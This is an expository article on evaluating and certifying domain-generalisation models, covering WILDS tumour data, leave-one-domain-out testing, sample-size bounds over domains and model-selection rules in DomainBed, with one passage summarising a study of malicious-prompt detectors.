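# Evaluating domain generalisation without the unseen domains, and certifying models against distribution shift

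## What is domain generalisation, and what should its evaluation measure?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from sources not used in training. Standard learning theory assumes that a model will be used on examples from the same distribution as its training examples, but this assumption often fails. For example, a model that tested well can start making mistakes when a clinic buys a different scanner or a wildlife project moves its cameras. Gilles Blanchard and colleagues first analysed the problem formally in 2011. Since then, researchers have built benchmarks for it, which are shared datasets with an agreed way of scoring, and some have tried to prove limits on how badly a model can perform when its data change.

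### Tumour detection in five hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic changes of data source, includes a medical case that shows the difficulty. Its 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, were cut into about 450,000 small square patches. The model must predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained networks on patches from three of the hospitals. On other patches from those three, the networks averaged 93.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, which they had picked because its slides looked the most different. At the fifth hospital, accuracy also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

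To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to read, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, recovering much of the loss, which suggests that the change of hospital caused it. Most of the variation between hospitals comes from staining, the dyeing of tissue before it goes under the microscope.

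Each hospital here is a *domain*, a data source with its own joint distribution $P_d(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. A *source domain* supplies training data. An *unseen domain* supplies no data for training, tuning or choosing among trained models. The fourth hospital was therefore not strictly unseen, because Koh and colleagues used its patches to decide when to stop training. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, but chose their network using only the three training hospitals. It reached 96.6% on held-back patches from those hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

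Both teams trained in the ordinary way, by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). ERM pools the source data and picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. Nothing in the formula refers to domains, and ERM is the baseline that every specialised method has to beat.

Larger models have not solved the hospital problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images for general use. For all but one, a classifier could identify the medical centre an image came from using the model's internal features, with 93–99% accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training to counter stain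 and scanner differences raised a cross-centre robustness score for every model tested, and that the scores converged at around 0.9.

### What can change between domains

A joint distribution splits in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift follow from asking which factor moves.

Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. A new stain that changes the colour of every patch, but not which tissue is tumour, is a rough example. Under *label shift*, the class proportions $P(y)$ change while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. Camera traps are an approximate example, since those in some locations record far more of one species, or far more empty frames, than those in others. Under *conditional shift*, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes, as it would if pathologists at two hospitals disagreed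 about which borderline tissue to mark as tumour. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of first-person video, uses "prior shift" for label shift and "concept shift" for conditional shift.

Real domains mix these kinds of shift, and a benchmark's design can hide one of them. Koh and colleagues made tumour patches 50% of every split, which removes the differences in class proportions that real hospitals with older or sicker patients would show. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of conditional shift fails when two domains' inputs do not overlap. If a certain shade of purple never occurs at the training hospitals, $P(y\mid x)$ is undefined there for a patch of that shade, so it cannot be compared with its value at a new hospital. Covariate shift is then an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

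### Leaving one domain out

The usual test is *leave-one-domain-out evaluation*. PACS, one of the most common datasets for it, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art painting, cartoon, photo and sketch. An experimenter sets the sketches aside, trains a model on the other three styles, picks settings such as the learning rate without looking at any sketch, and measures accuracy on the sketches. The experimenter then repeats the process from scratch for each of the other styles. The score is the average of the four accuracies.

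Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran this procedure for nine training methods on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, held back a fifth of each domain to choose among the settings, and repeated the study three times. ERM scored 88.1% on art paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches, an average of 85.7%. ERM scores much higher with newer networks. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, list 93.7% for ERM on a network pretrained on a very large set of captioned images, and 97% to 99% for the best methods.

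The four results behind the 85.7% average span almost 20 points between styles. Each comes from a separate network trained on three of the styles. The average doesn't include the network that someone would finally use, which would be trained on all four.

These datasets have many images but few domains. The counts below come from Cheng and colleagues, except those in the last two rows, which come from Koh and colleagues.

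| Dataset | What a domain is | Domains | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | image style | 4 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | photo collection | 4 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | image style | 4 | 15,558 |
| TerraIncognita | camera-trap location | 4 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | image style | 6 | 586,575 |
| Camelyon17 (the tumour data) | hospital | 5 | 455,954 |
| iWildCam | camera trap | 323 | 203,029 |

Most image datasets have few domains, though iWildCam is an exception. Rotated MNIST, which rotates handwritten digits by angles from 0° to 75°, has six domains, one for each angle. DomainNet has half a million images but also only six domains, so it yields six test results. How much anyone can infer about a seventh domain depends far more on the number of domains than on the number of images.

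### Why a random split misleads

An easier test would be to shuffle all the data together, hold back a random fifth and test on that. Cross-validation repeats this with a different fifth each time, so that every example is tested once. If a share $q_d$ of the data comes from domain $d$, a random split estimates the loss on $\sum_d q_d P_d$, the same mixture the model trained on. For the tumour networks, this gives the 93.2%, which correctly measures performance at hospitals already in the training set but doesn't measure performance at new ones.

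Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the results of the two tests can differ. The task was to flag malicious prompts, which try to make a language model produce harmful material, ignore its instructions or obey commands hidden in an email or web page. Fomin gathered 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related datasets to leave 17. He recorded a language model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its answer) for each prompt and fitted a linear classifier to them. He scored this kind of classifier both by five-fold cross-validation and by leaving out one whole dataset at a time.

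With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The gap varied more between individual datasets. On one, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% when the rest of that dataset was missing from training, and on another it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

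This is partly because of how people assemble such collections. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so in those 11 any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. Such features are easy to find, since a classifier trained to name the source dataset from the same activations was right 89.1% of the time. Under a random split, a classifier can correctly label a prompt as harmless by recognising the formatting of a corporate email archive, but learning that formatting is no help when the archive is left out of training.

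This cannot explain the whole gap, because on five datasets that mix both classes the gap was 12.5 points, larger than the overall figure. AUC also hardly changed when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, so he does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap. The AUC figure may slightly exaggerate the gap, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ. The accuracies for single datasets avoid that problem, although the two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of it. These caveats do not justify evaluating on a random split, but they do mean that the exact size of the gap depends on the collection of datasets. Fomin acknowledges this and adds that if the datasets share their methods of construction, even leaving one out will understate the loss in real use.

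### Three quantities an evaluation might target

Leaving out domains gives a handful of numbers, one for each domain. What they are supposed to estimate is a separate choice. Write

$$R_d(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

for the expected loss of model $f$ in domain $d$. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the error rate. Suppose also that domains come from some population with distribution $Q$. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, suggest thinking of $Q$ as a distribution over candidate hospitals. There are then at least three reasonable targets.

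The average loss over the population is

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}\big[R_d(f)\big].$$

The loss that a stated share $\alpha$ of domains stays under is the $\alpha$-quantile

$$R_{\alpha}(f)=\inf\big\{t:\ \Pr_{d\sim Q}\big(R_d(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

The worst loss over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of domains is

$$R_{\max}(f)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal{D}}R_d(f).$$

The average, quantile and worst-case errors can differ a great deal. If a model has an error rate of 5% at 90 of 100 equally likely hospitals, 20% at nine and 50% at one, its average error is 6.8%, its 95% quantile is 20% and its worst error is 50%. A company selling the model to all 100 might reasonably judge it by its average error, but that average doesn't reflect the risk to patients at the last hospital, where the model is wrong half the time.

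Eastwood and colleagues argue for the quantile. A model with a good average can still fail on a large group of domains, they say, while training against the worst case tends to produce overcautious models that guard against unlikely events. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, give a way to get from the average to most domains. For a domain drawn from $Q$, with probability at least $1-\kappa$,

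$$R_d(f)\le R_{\text{avg}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_{q\sim Q}\big[R_q(f)\big]}.$$

In the imaginary case the standard deviation of the error across hospitals is about 6.1 points, so with $\kappa=0.05$ the inequality bounds the 95% quantile of the error at about 33%. The true quantile is 20%. The bound holds, but it requires the variance across the whole population, which is hard to estimate well from four or five domains.

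Benchmark scores are closest to $R_{\text{avg}}$, but they estimate it without bias only if the domains are a random sample from $Q$, which they usually are not. The four styles in PACS were chosen by hand. Koh and colleagues chose their fifth hospital because it looked unusual, so its 70.3% reflects a bad case more than an average one, but it is not the worst loss over any stated set.

### Why every evaluation needs an assumption

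The worst loss over all possible domains is useless as a target for evaluation, because it is the same for every model. For any classifier that gives one label to each input, one can construct a domain with ordinary inputs in which every label differs from the classifier's, so that its error there is 100%.

A classifier's prediction does not change whether tissue is healthy, so suppose that one fixed rule labels every input in every domain, which rules out conditional shift. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. The learner knows a list of candidate rules that includes the true one, and sees correctly labelled inputs one domain at a time. It succeeds when it labels every input correctly, including all those in domains it has not yet seen. They proved that if there are more than two candidate rules and infinitely many inputs, no fixed number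 of training domains is enough for every way of dividing the inputs into domains.

An example with three yes-or-no rules shows why. On any input at least two of the three must agree, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training domains contain only such inputs, the learner cannot tell which rule of the pair is correct, and whatever it learns will be wrong on some input for at least one of them. Requiring a correct answer on every input is a strict standard, but Yang and colleagues note that allowing some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A guarantee still needs some assumption that relates the training domains to the later ones.

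*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves that learning becomes possible, given enough training domains, when the domains meet certain restrictions, such as the inputs of each class following a bell-shaped distribution in every domain. It is hard to choose a restriction that is both true and useful. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that assumptions that are too strong will not hold in real problems, while assumptions that are too weak have no practical consequences.

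A benchmark tests a model on a sample of domains, so its score is evidence about performance on a new domain only to the extent that the new domain resembles the sample. A *certificate* is a proved upper bound on a model's expected loss for every distribution in a set, usually a *divergence ball*, which contains all distributions within a stated distance of a reference distribution such as that of the training data. A certificate is meant to bound $R_{\max}$ without a sample of new domains, but someone has to choose the size of the set, and the bound doesn't apply to a hospital whose distribution falls outside it.

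## How much can a handful of domains say about the next one?

A test on many thousands of tissue patches from one hospital gives a precise error rate for that hospital, but it is only one observation of how error rates vary between hospitals. Suppose that a fixed model's error rate averages 20% across a population of hospitals, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Someone tests it at $n$ hospitals, with $m$ patches from each, and averages the results. The variance of that average is

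$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{v}{nm},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between hospitals and $v$ is the average variance of a single patch's error within one. With four hospitals and 1,000 patches from each, the standard error is 4.05 points. Ten times as many patches brings it down to 4.00, while four more hospitals bring it down to 2.9.

The calculations below therefore use the number of domains as the sample size. They assume that the domains are independent draws from one population $Q$ and, except where $m$ appears, that each has enough examples to estimate its error rate precisely. The first assumption rarely holds for benchmarks, and the end of this section covers cases where it fails.

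### The chance that the next domain is the worst so far

Take a model that someone has finished training, and test it on $n$ domains that played no part in the training. Together with the next domain, that makes $n+1$ error rates. Independent draws from one population are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next domain is therefore the worst of all with probability at most

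$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The probability is exactly this if ties cannot occur, and lower if they can. It is 25% for three tested domains and 5% for 19. Model size and the number of images don't affect it.

This result concerns only the ranking, so a next domain that is worse than all the others could be worse by one point or by 50. The 25% is also an average over all possible sets of three domains. An experimenter who happened to draw three easy hospitals faces a higher chance that the next one is worse than all of them, and has no way of knowing that the chance is higher.

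A stronger claim is that most domains in the population are acceptable, where "acceptable" means an error rate below some limit fixed before the test. If a share $p$ of domains is acceptable, then $n$ random domains all pass with probability $p^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% are acceptable, having seen no failure, one needs

$$0.9^{\,n}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\approx 28.4,$$

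which means 29 domains. If one of the tested domains fails, the same claim takes 46. Claiming that 95% of domains are acceptable takes 59 with no failures. Three successes support very little, since a model that fails on 63% of domains will still pass three in a row about one time in 20.

### Leave-one-domain-out scores are not independent tests

The four PACS results don't fit these formulas with $n=4$, because both calculations need a single fixed model and each result comes from a different network. These networks also share training data. The network tested on sketches and the one tested on cartoons, for example, both learned from the art paintings and the photos. The sketches are test data for one network and training data for the other three, so an unusual set of sketches would affect all four scores in ways that are hard to predict.

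Each individual PACS network has only one test domain, so the chance that it does worse on the next domain can be as high as one half. The final network is trained on all four styles, which leaves no domain to test it on. The tumour benchmark comes closer to meeting the formulas' assumptions because it tests one network at hospitals outside the training set, but there are only two such hospitals, and only one was strictly unseen.

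### Bounding the average error of a model trained on the same domains

Most projects cannot set aside 29 domains for testing. An alternative from learning theory is to bound a model's error on new domains using its error on the training domains. The bound must include an allowance in case training picked a model that happens to suit those particular domains.

Li and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each. Write $\hat R(f)$ for the average training loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every model $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

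$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\big[\mathcal R_{n}(\mathcal F)+\mathcal R_{mn}(\mathcal F)\big]+s(n)+s(mn),\qquad s(k)=3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

The two $\mathcal R$ terms are *Rademacher complexities*, which measure how well models in the class can match random labels. $\mathcal R_{mn}$ allows for overfitting to the examples, and $\mathcal R_n$ for overfitting to the domains. The terms $s(n)$ and $s(mn)$ allow for the chance that the sampled domains and examples, respectively, are unrepresentative.

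Consider three PACS styles with about 7,500 images between them, and set $\delta=0.05$, which gives 90% confidence. The sampling term for images is 0.047. The sampling term for domains is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{6}}\approx 2.35.$$

Training on five of DomainNet's six domains gives the bound a domain term of 1.82. Since no loss can exceed 1, the bound is then vacuous even for a model with no training errors. The domain term drops below 1 only at 17 training domains, and reaches 0.1 at about 1,660.

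The table compares this term with the two earlier calculations. The columns measure different things, and the middle two apply only to a fixed model tested on domains it was not trained on.

| Domains | Chance that the next is the worst | Failing share still possible after no failures (95% confidence) | Domain sampling term ($\delta=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% | 2.35 |
| 5 | 17% | 45% | 1.82 |
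| 19 | 5% | 15% | 0.93 |
| 29 | 3.3% | 9.8% | 0.76 |
| 323 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.23 |
| 1,660 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.10 |

The figure of 1,660 is partly due to a loose proof technique. For one fixed model tested on separate domains, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, implies that 150 domains are enough to show with 95% confidence that the average error is at most 0.1 above the measured error. That is far fewer than 1,660, but still far more than most of the benchmarks have.

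Although the bound is numerically useless, it suggests that a model meant for new domains should be simpler than one meant for the domains it trained on, because it has an extra way to overfit. Li and colleagues found support for this when they tested linear classifiers on six datasets. The best setting for an unseen domain always penalised complexity more heavily than the best setting for the training domains.

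### Can a better training method get by with fewer domains?

In a 2024 revision of the same work under a new title, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, asked how far any method could improve on ERM. They compared ERM's expected loss with that of the best model in the class. For typical classes the gap shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

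and on the hardest problems no other method's gap shrinks faster. This holds under covariate shift, and they reach similar conclusions when the domains must also lie within a set distance of each other or cover the same inputs. A method that is to do substantially better needs some further knowledge about the problem.

The revision also gives a high-confidence inequality that no longer has a separate sampling term for domains. As printed, this cannot be right. If the class contains only one model, both complexity terms are zero, and the inequality would imply that enough images from a single domain are sufficient to estimate the average error over all domains. The results about expected loss don't have this problem.

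Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, reached a similar limit by a different proof. They showed that on some problems, even with unlimited data from every training domain, any algorithm needs a number of domains that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give an actual number of domains.

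In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ERM became more accurate as they added training domains. They used ColoredMNIST, where the task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones and the link between a digit's colour and its label varies by domain. In the test domain, colour carries no information about the label, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed 75%. ERM scored 67.0% with four training domains, 71.4% with six, 73.3% with 30 and 74.4% with 192. Wang and colleagues could create as many domains as they wanted by changing a single number, the strength of the colour link. Hospitals differ in many more ways than that, so these results may well be too optimistic for them.

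### From the average to most domains

A bound on the average leaves open how bad an individual domain can be. To close part of this gap, Li and colleagues use the inequality given earlier, which is *Cantelli's inequality*, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. The derivation takes a few lines. Let $R$ be the error rate in a random domain, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any $t>0$ and $c\ge 0$, if $R-\mu\ge t$ then $(R-\mu+c)^2\ge(t+c)^2$, so Markov's inequality gives

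$$\Pr(R-\mu\ge t)\le\frac{\mathbb E\big[(R-\mu+c)^2\big]}{(t+c)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+c^2}{(t+c)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $c=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability $\kappa$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}.$$

For 95% confidence, the square root is $\sqrt{19}\approx 4.36$. If the mean error is 20% and the spread is 8 points, the error rate in a new domain is at most about 55% with probability at least 95%.

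If error rates followed a bell curve, the corresponding figure would be 33%. Cantelli's inequality gives 55% because it holds for any distribution with the same mean and spread, and some of those distributions reach that figure. Suppose 95% of hospitals have an error rate of 18.2% and the other 5% have one of 54.9%. The mean is still 20% and the spread 8 points, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the population than its mean and spread.

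Even the spread is hard to estimate. The four ERM results on PACS have a mean error of 14.3% and a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Even if one pretends that they are independent tests of one model and that error rates are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 5 to 34 points. Cantelli's bound on the error would be about 37% at the low end of that interval and over 100% at the high end.

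Li and colleagues derive a limit on the spread from the bound on the average instead of estimating the spread directly. This works because losses between 0 and 1 with a small mean cannot vary much. The method is safe but gives very loose bounds. If the average error is known only to be at most 20%, the bound on the error in a new domain at 95% confidence exceeds 100%.

### Quantile risk minimisation

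Another option is to estimate the quantile directly. Eastwood and colleagues do this during training, using *quantile risk minimisation*. They assume that training and test domains are drawn from the same population, and look for the model with the lowest $\alpha$-quantile of error.

A few training domains give too few error rates to estimate the quantile directly, so the algorithm places a small bell curve over each domain's error rate and adds the curves together. It then reads the quantile off the smoothed distribution and adjusts the model to lower it. Smoothing allows for domains worse than any seen so far, and the width of the curves determines how much worse. If the error rates in three domains are 10%, 20% and 30%, a standard rule for the width puts the 95% quantile at about 39%, while half that width puts it at about 34%. Three domains are too few to show which width is better, because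 only one domain in 20 should lie beyond the 95% quantile.

The accompanying theorem holds for all models in the class at once. As the number of examples and domains grows, the estimated $\alpha$-quantile approaches a true quantile whose level approaches $\alpha$. The simplified statement doesn't specify how many domains are needed, and Eastwood and colleagues say a tight bound needs many. To argue that the method works with few domains, they rely on experiments in which it outperformed the alternatives on several benchmarks.

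For one fixed model, the worst error across 29 tested domains is an upper limit on the 90% quantile with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as before. The same limit for the 95% quantile requires 59 domains. Estimating every quantile level to within 5 percentage points requires about 740, by a standard inequality. Choosing the model on the same domains can only increase these numbers.

### Forecast intervals from economics

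Economists face a similar problem when they fit a model of behaviour to one group of people and apply it to another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) derives a guarantee that allows for retraining and for overlap between training sets.

Starting from $n$ domains, they train on $r$ of them, test on one of the others, and repeat this for every possible choice. They then pool all the errors and take a high quantile of the pool, at level $\tau$. If the domains are independent draws from one population, a model trained on $r$ randomly chosen domains will have an error below that quantile in the next domain with probability at least

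$$\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

The fraction comes from counting entries in the same table of errors, extended to all $n+1$ domains, including the next one. The future error is equally likely to be any entry in this larger table, but the analyst can fill in only the entries that don't involve the next domain, which are $(n-r)/(n+1)$ of the total.

Setting $r=0$ and taking the largest error gives the fixed-model case, where the next domain's error is no larger than the largest so far with probability $n/(n+1)$. A 95% guarantee then requires 19 domains. Training on one domain raises this to 39, and training on three raises it to 79.

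Leave-one-domain-out evaluation is the case $r=n-1$, where the guaranteed probability is at most $1/(n+1)$, or 20% for PACS. This guarantee is very weak, but the true probability may be much higher under the upper limit that Andrews and colleagues also derive. Leave-one-out models can still be useful with a suitable analysis. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends a modified jackknife, a method built on such models, to exchangeable domains, where it produces prediction intervals for individual outcomes.

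Andrews and colleagues used data on 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 papers to predict the sure amount of money a person would consider as good as a given lottery. When the training and test data came from the same group, flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed standard economic models in most groups. When the data came from different groups, the economic models did better. Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error in the new group by the lowest error any method reached when fitted to that group directly. For cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, the interval for this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it ran from 1.02 to 6.42. The intervals were nearly identical on a subset of groups that had all seen the same lotteries, so the random forest's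 poorer performance seems to come from unfamiliar lotteries.

Even with 44 domains, these intervals between the 5th and 95th percentiles are guaranteed only 81% coverage. Thirty of the 44 domains come from a single study across countries, so they may not be independent. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with each paper as one domain and found similar patterns, but with 14 domains the guaranteed coverage is only 65%.

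### The domain shattering dimension

The number of domains needed also depends on how much the candidate models can differ in where they succeed. Dwork, Hu and Shao made this precise in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025). They assume that the domains are independent draws and that at least one candidate classifier has a tolerable error rate in every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

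Let $\tau$ be a limit on the error rate and $a$ a margin. The candidates *shatter* a set of domains if, for each of its subsets, some candidate has an error rate below $\tau-a$ on every domain in the subset and above $\tau$ on every other domain in the set. Shattering two domains takes four candidates: one that does well on both, one that does badly on both, and one that does well on each alone. The *domain shattering dimension* $g$ is the size of the largest set that the candidates can shatter. If $g$ is large, a candidate can do well on some domains and still do badly on many others. If all the domains are similar enough, $g$ is 1.

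ERM can fail here. Suppose that one candidate has an error rate of 30% everywhere, while another makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 50% in the rest. The second has the lower average, 25%, so ERM picks it even if the limit is 30%. Dwork and colleagues instead pick the candidate whose worst error over the training domains is lowest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains in which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

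$$\frac{g\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also proved that no algorithm can do better than order $(g+\log(1/\delta))/n$ in general, for a slightly enlarged family of domains and a somewhat stricter error limit. If $g=10$, the unspecified constants are set to 1, and the target is a failing share of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the lower limit is about 130 domains and the upper limit about 8,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because the constants could be quite different and nobody knows $g$ for a large network on real hospitals. $g$ is at most of order $V\log(1/a)$, where $V$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. $V$ is enormous for modern networks, so this limit on $g$ is of little practical help.

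### Predicting a set of labels

A model can also give several labels when its confidence is low. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* uses this approach to aim for a fixed standard in nearly every domain. A predictor meets the standard in a domain if, for each class, its set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time. The sets should also be small, because a predictor could always meet the standard by listing every label.

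The domains are again independent draws. The number needed to estimate the failing share to within $\epsilon$, for all predictors in a class at once, is of order

$$\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is a VC dimension that counts domains instead of inputs. For linear predictors with two or more input features, $D$ is infinite unless one restricts the domains, and then no number is enough for this kind of guarantee. It becomes finite under the bell-shaped restriction described earlier, if each class's distribution also keeps the same shape in every domain, apart from its centre and overall size. For two classes and ten features, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula for that case gives about 5,500 domains times an unspecified constant.

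The experiments used far fewer domains. On the tumour data, with each patient as a domain, an ordinary classifier met the 90% standard for 63% of new patients. A cautious method sets a separate threshold for each training domain and includes a label if its score passes any of them. It met the standard for 93% of patients, but its sets for the median patient averaged 1.79 labels. Since there are only two labels, tumour and healthy, the sets usually contained both. A method trained to keep its sets small met the standard for 71% of patients, with an average of 1.05 labels. Treating patients as domains also tests generalisation to new patients rather than to new hospitals, because the patients were split at random and a new one may come from a hospital already in the training set.

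### When the domains are not a random sample

All of these numbers depend on random sampling, which most benchmarks lack. Hospitals that share their data are presumably those with digital scanners, research staff and a willingness to take part. Testing even 1,000 of these volunteers would not reveal a failure that occurs only at the other hospitals. If 29 volunteer hospitals all pass, that supports the claim that the model performs acceptably at 90% or more of such hospitals. But if a fifth of the hospitals that will use the model are of a different kind, the results are consistent with an overall failure rate of up to 28%. A benchmark whose domains leave out the harmful kinds of change has the same problem.

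Researchers who run public policy trials have studied this kind of selection. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) reports that education trials tend to recruit school districts that are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. In a federal reading programme, the measured effect was significantly smaller in samples chosen this way than across all the funded districts. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes choosing sites to guard against specific threats of this kind, which people must name before the study begins.

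If the sampled domains and the later ones come from different but overlapping populations, part of the guarantee survives. Andrews and colleagues suppose that no kind of domain is more than $\Gamma$ times as likely, or less than $1/\Gamma$ times as likely, in the later population as in the sampled one. After reweighting the observed errors to match the later population, the guaranteed probability becomes

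$$\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2}.$$

With 44 domains, one of them used for training, and $\tau=0.95$, this is 91% for $\Gamma=1$, 85% for $\Gamma=2$ and 59% for $\Gamma=5$. An analyst who doesn't know the right weights has to use the worst ones that $\Gamma$ allows, which also raises the error limit. No finite $\Gamma$ covers a kind of domain that the sampled population lacks.

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) does not assume that domains are drawn from a population, and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the later one. Its motivating example is a diagnostic tool that large research hospitals develop and remote clinics then use. Each training domain rules out the candidate classifiers that do badly on it, and the learner must do nearly as well in the new domain as the worst of the remaining candidates. This guarantee is strong if the training hospitals are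 varied enough that every remaining candidate also works at the clinic. If the hospitals are all alike, some remaining candidates may fail badly there, which would make the guarantee vacuous. One cannot tell which case holds from the hospitals' data alone. In the worst case, labelled data from the clinic does not reduce the amount of hospital data needed unless there is enough of it to train a model without the hospitals.

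## Were the test domains really unseen?

Performance on a test domain is evidence of performance on new domains only if the test domain had no influence on the model, which is hard to guarantee on a benchmark. The dataset usually includes labels for every domain, so experimenters can use the test domain, deliberately or not, when they choose among trained models. Most experiments also start from a network pretrained on a large, general image collection, which may include many images like those in the test domain. In either case, the model may score higher on the test domain than it would on a really new one.

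### Choosing among trained models

Experimenters usually train many versions of a network with different settings and keep one. In ordinary machine learning, they keep the version that does best on held-back examples from the distribution they will test on. In domain generalisation, they are not supposed to have examples from the test domain, such as the sketches in the PACS dataset, and some did not report how they chose a version. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in 2020 that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Their testbed, DomainBed, applies three selection rules to every method.

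The PACS scores given earlier rely on *training-domain validation*, which pools the held-back art paintings, cartoons and photos and keeps the model version that is most accurate on them. This method assumes that the sketches are similar enough to the other styles for the same version to be best on both.

*Leave-one-domain-out validation* repeats the main test within the source domains. For each setting, the experimenter trains three networks, leaving out a different source style each time, and averages their accuracies on the omitted styles. The experimenter then trains a final network on all three styles with the best setting. This method assumes that the source and test domains come from one population. It is more like the real task, but each setting gets only three test results, from networks trained on two styles instead of three.

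*Test-domain validation*, or oracle selection, keeps the version of a network that is most accurate on a held-back sample of sketches. No version is trained on sketches, but the sketch labels are used to choose among the versions. Suppose 20 versions do equally well on the source styles, and their accuracies on sketches follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will then be about 3.7 points above the average version. It is better at sketches, but someone without labels for a new domain could not select a version this way and would not get the extra points.

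Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid benchmarking method. They included it to see how much a better selection rule might improve results, and allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test domain. Without some limit, an experimenter could train on the test domain itself.

### What DomainBed found

The experiments involved training 45,900 networks. ERM matched the specialised methods under all three rules, and none of those methods beat its average accuracy by more than one percentage point. The table also shows ColoredMNIST results for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns features for which the same final classifier is best in every source domain.

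| Selection rule | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best other method, same average | ERM on ColoredMNIST | IRM on ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

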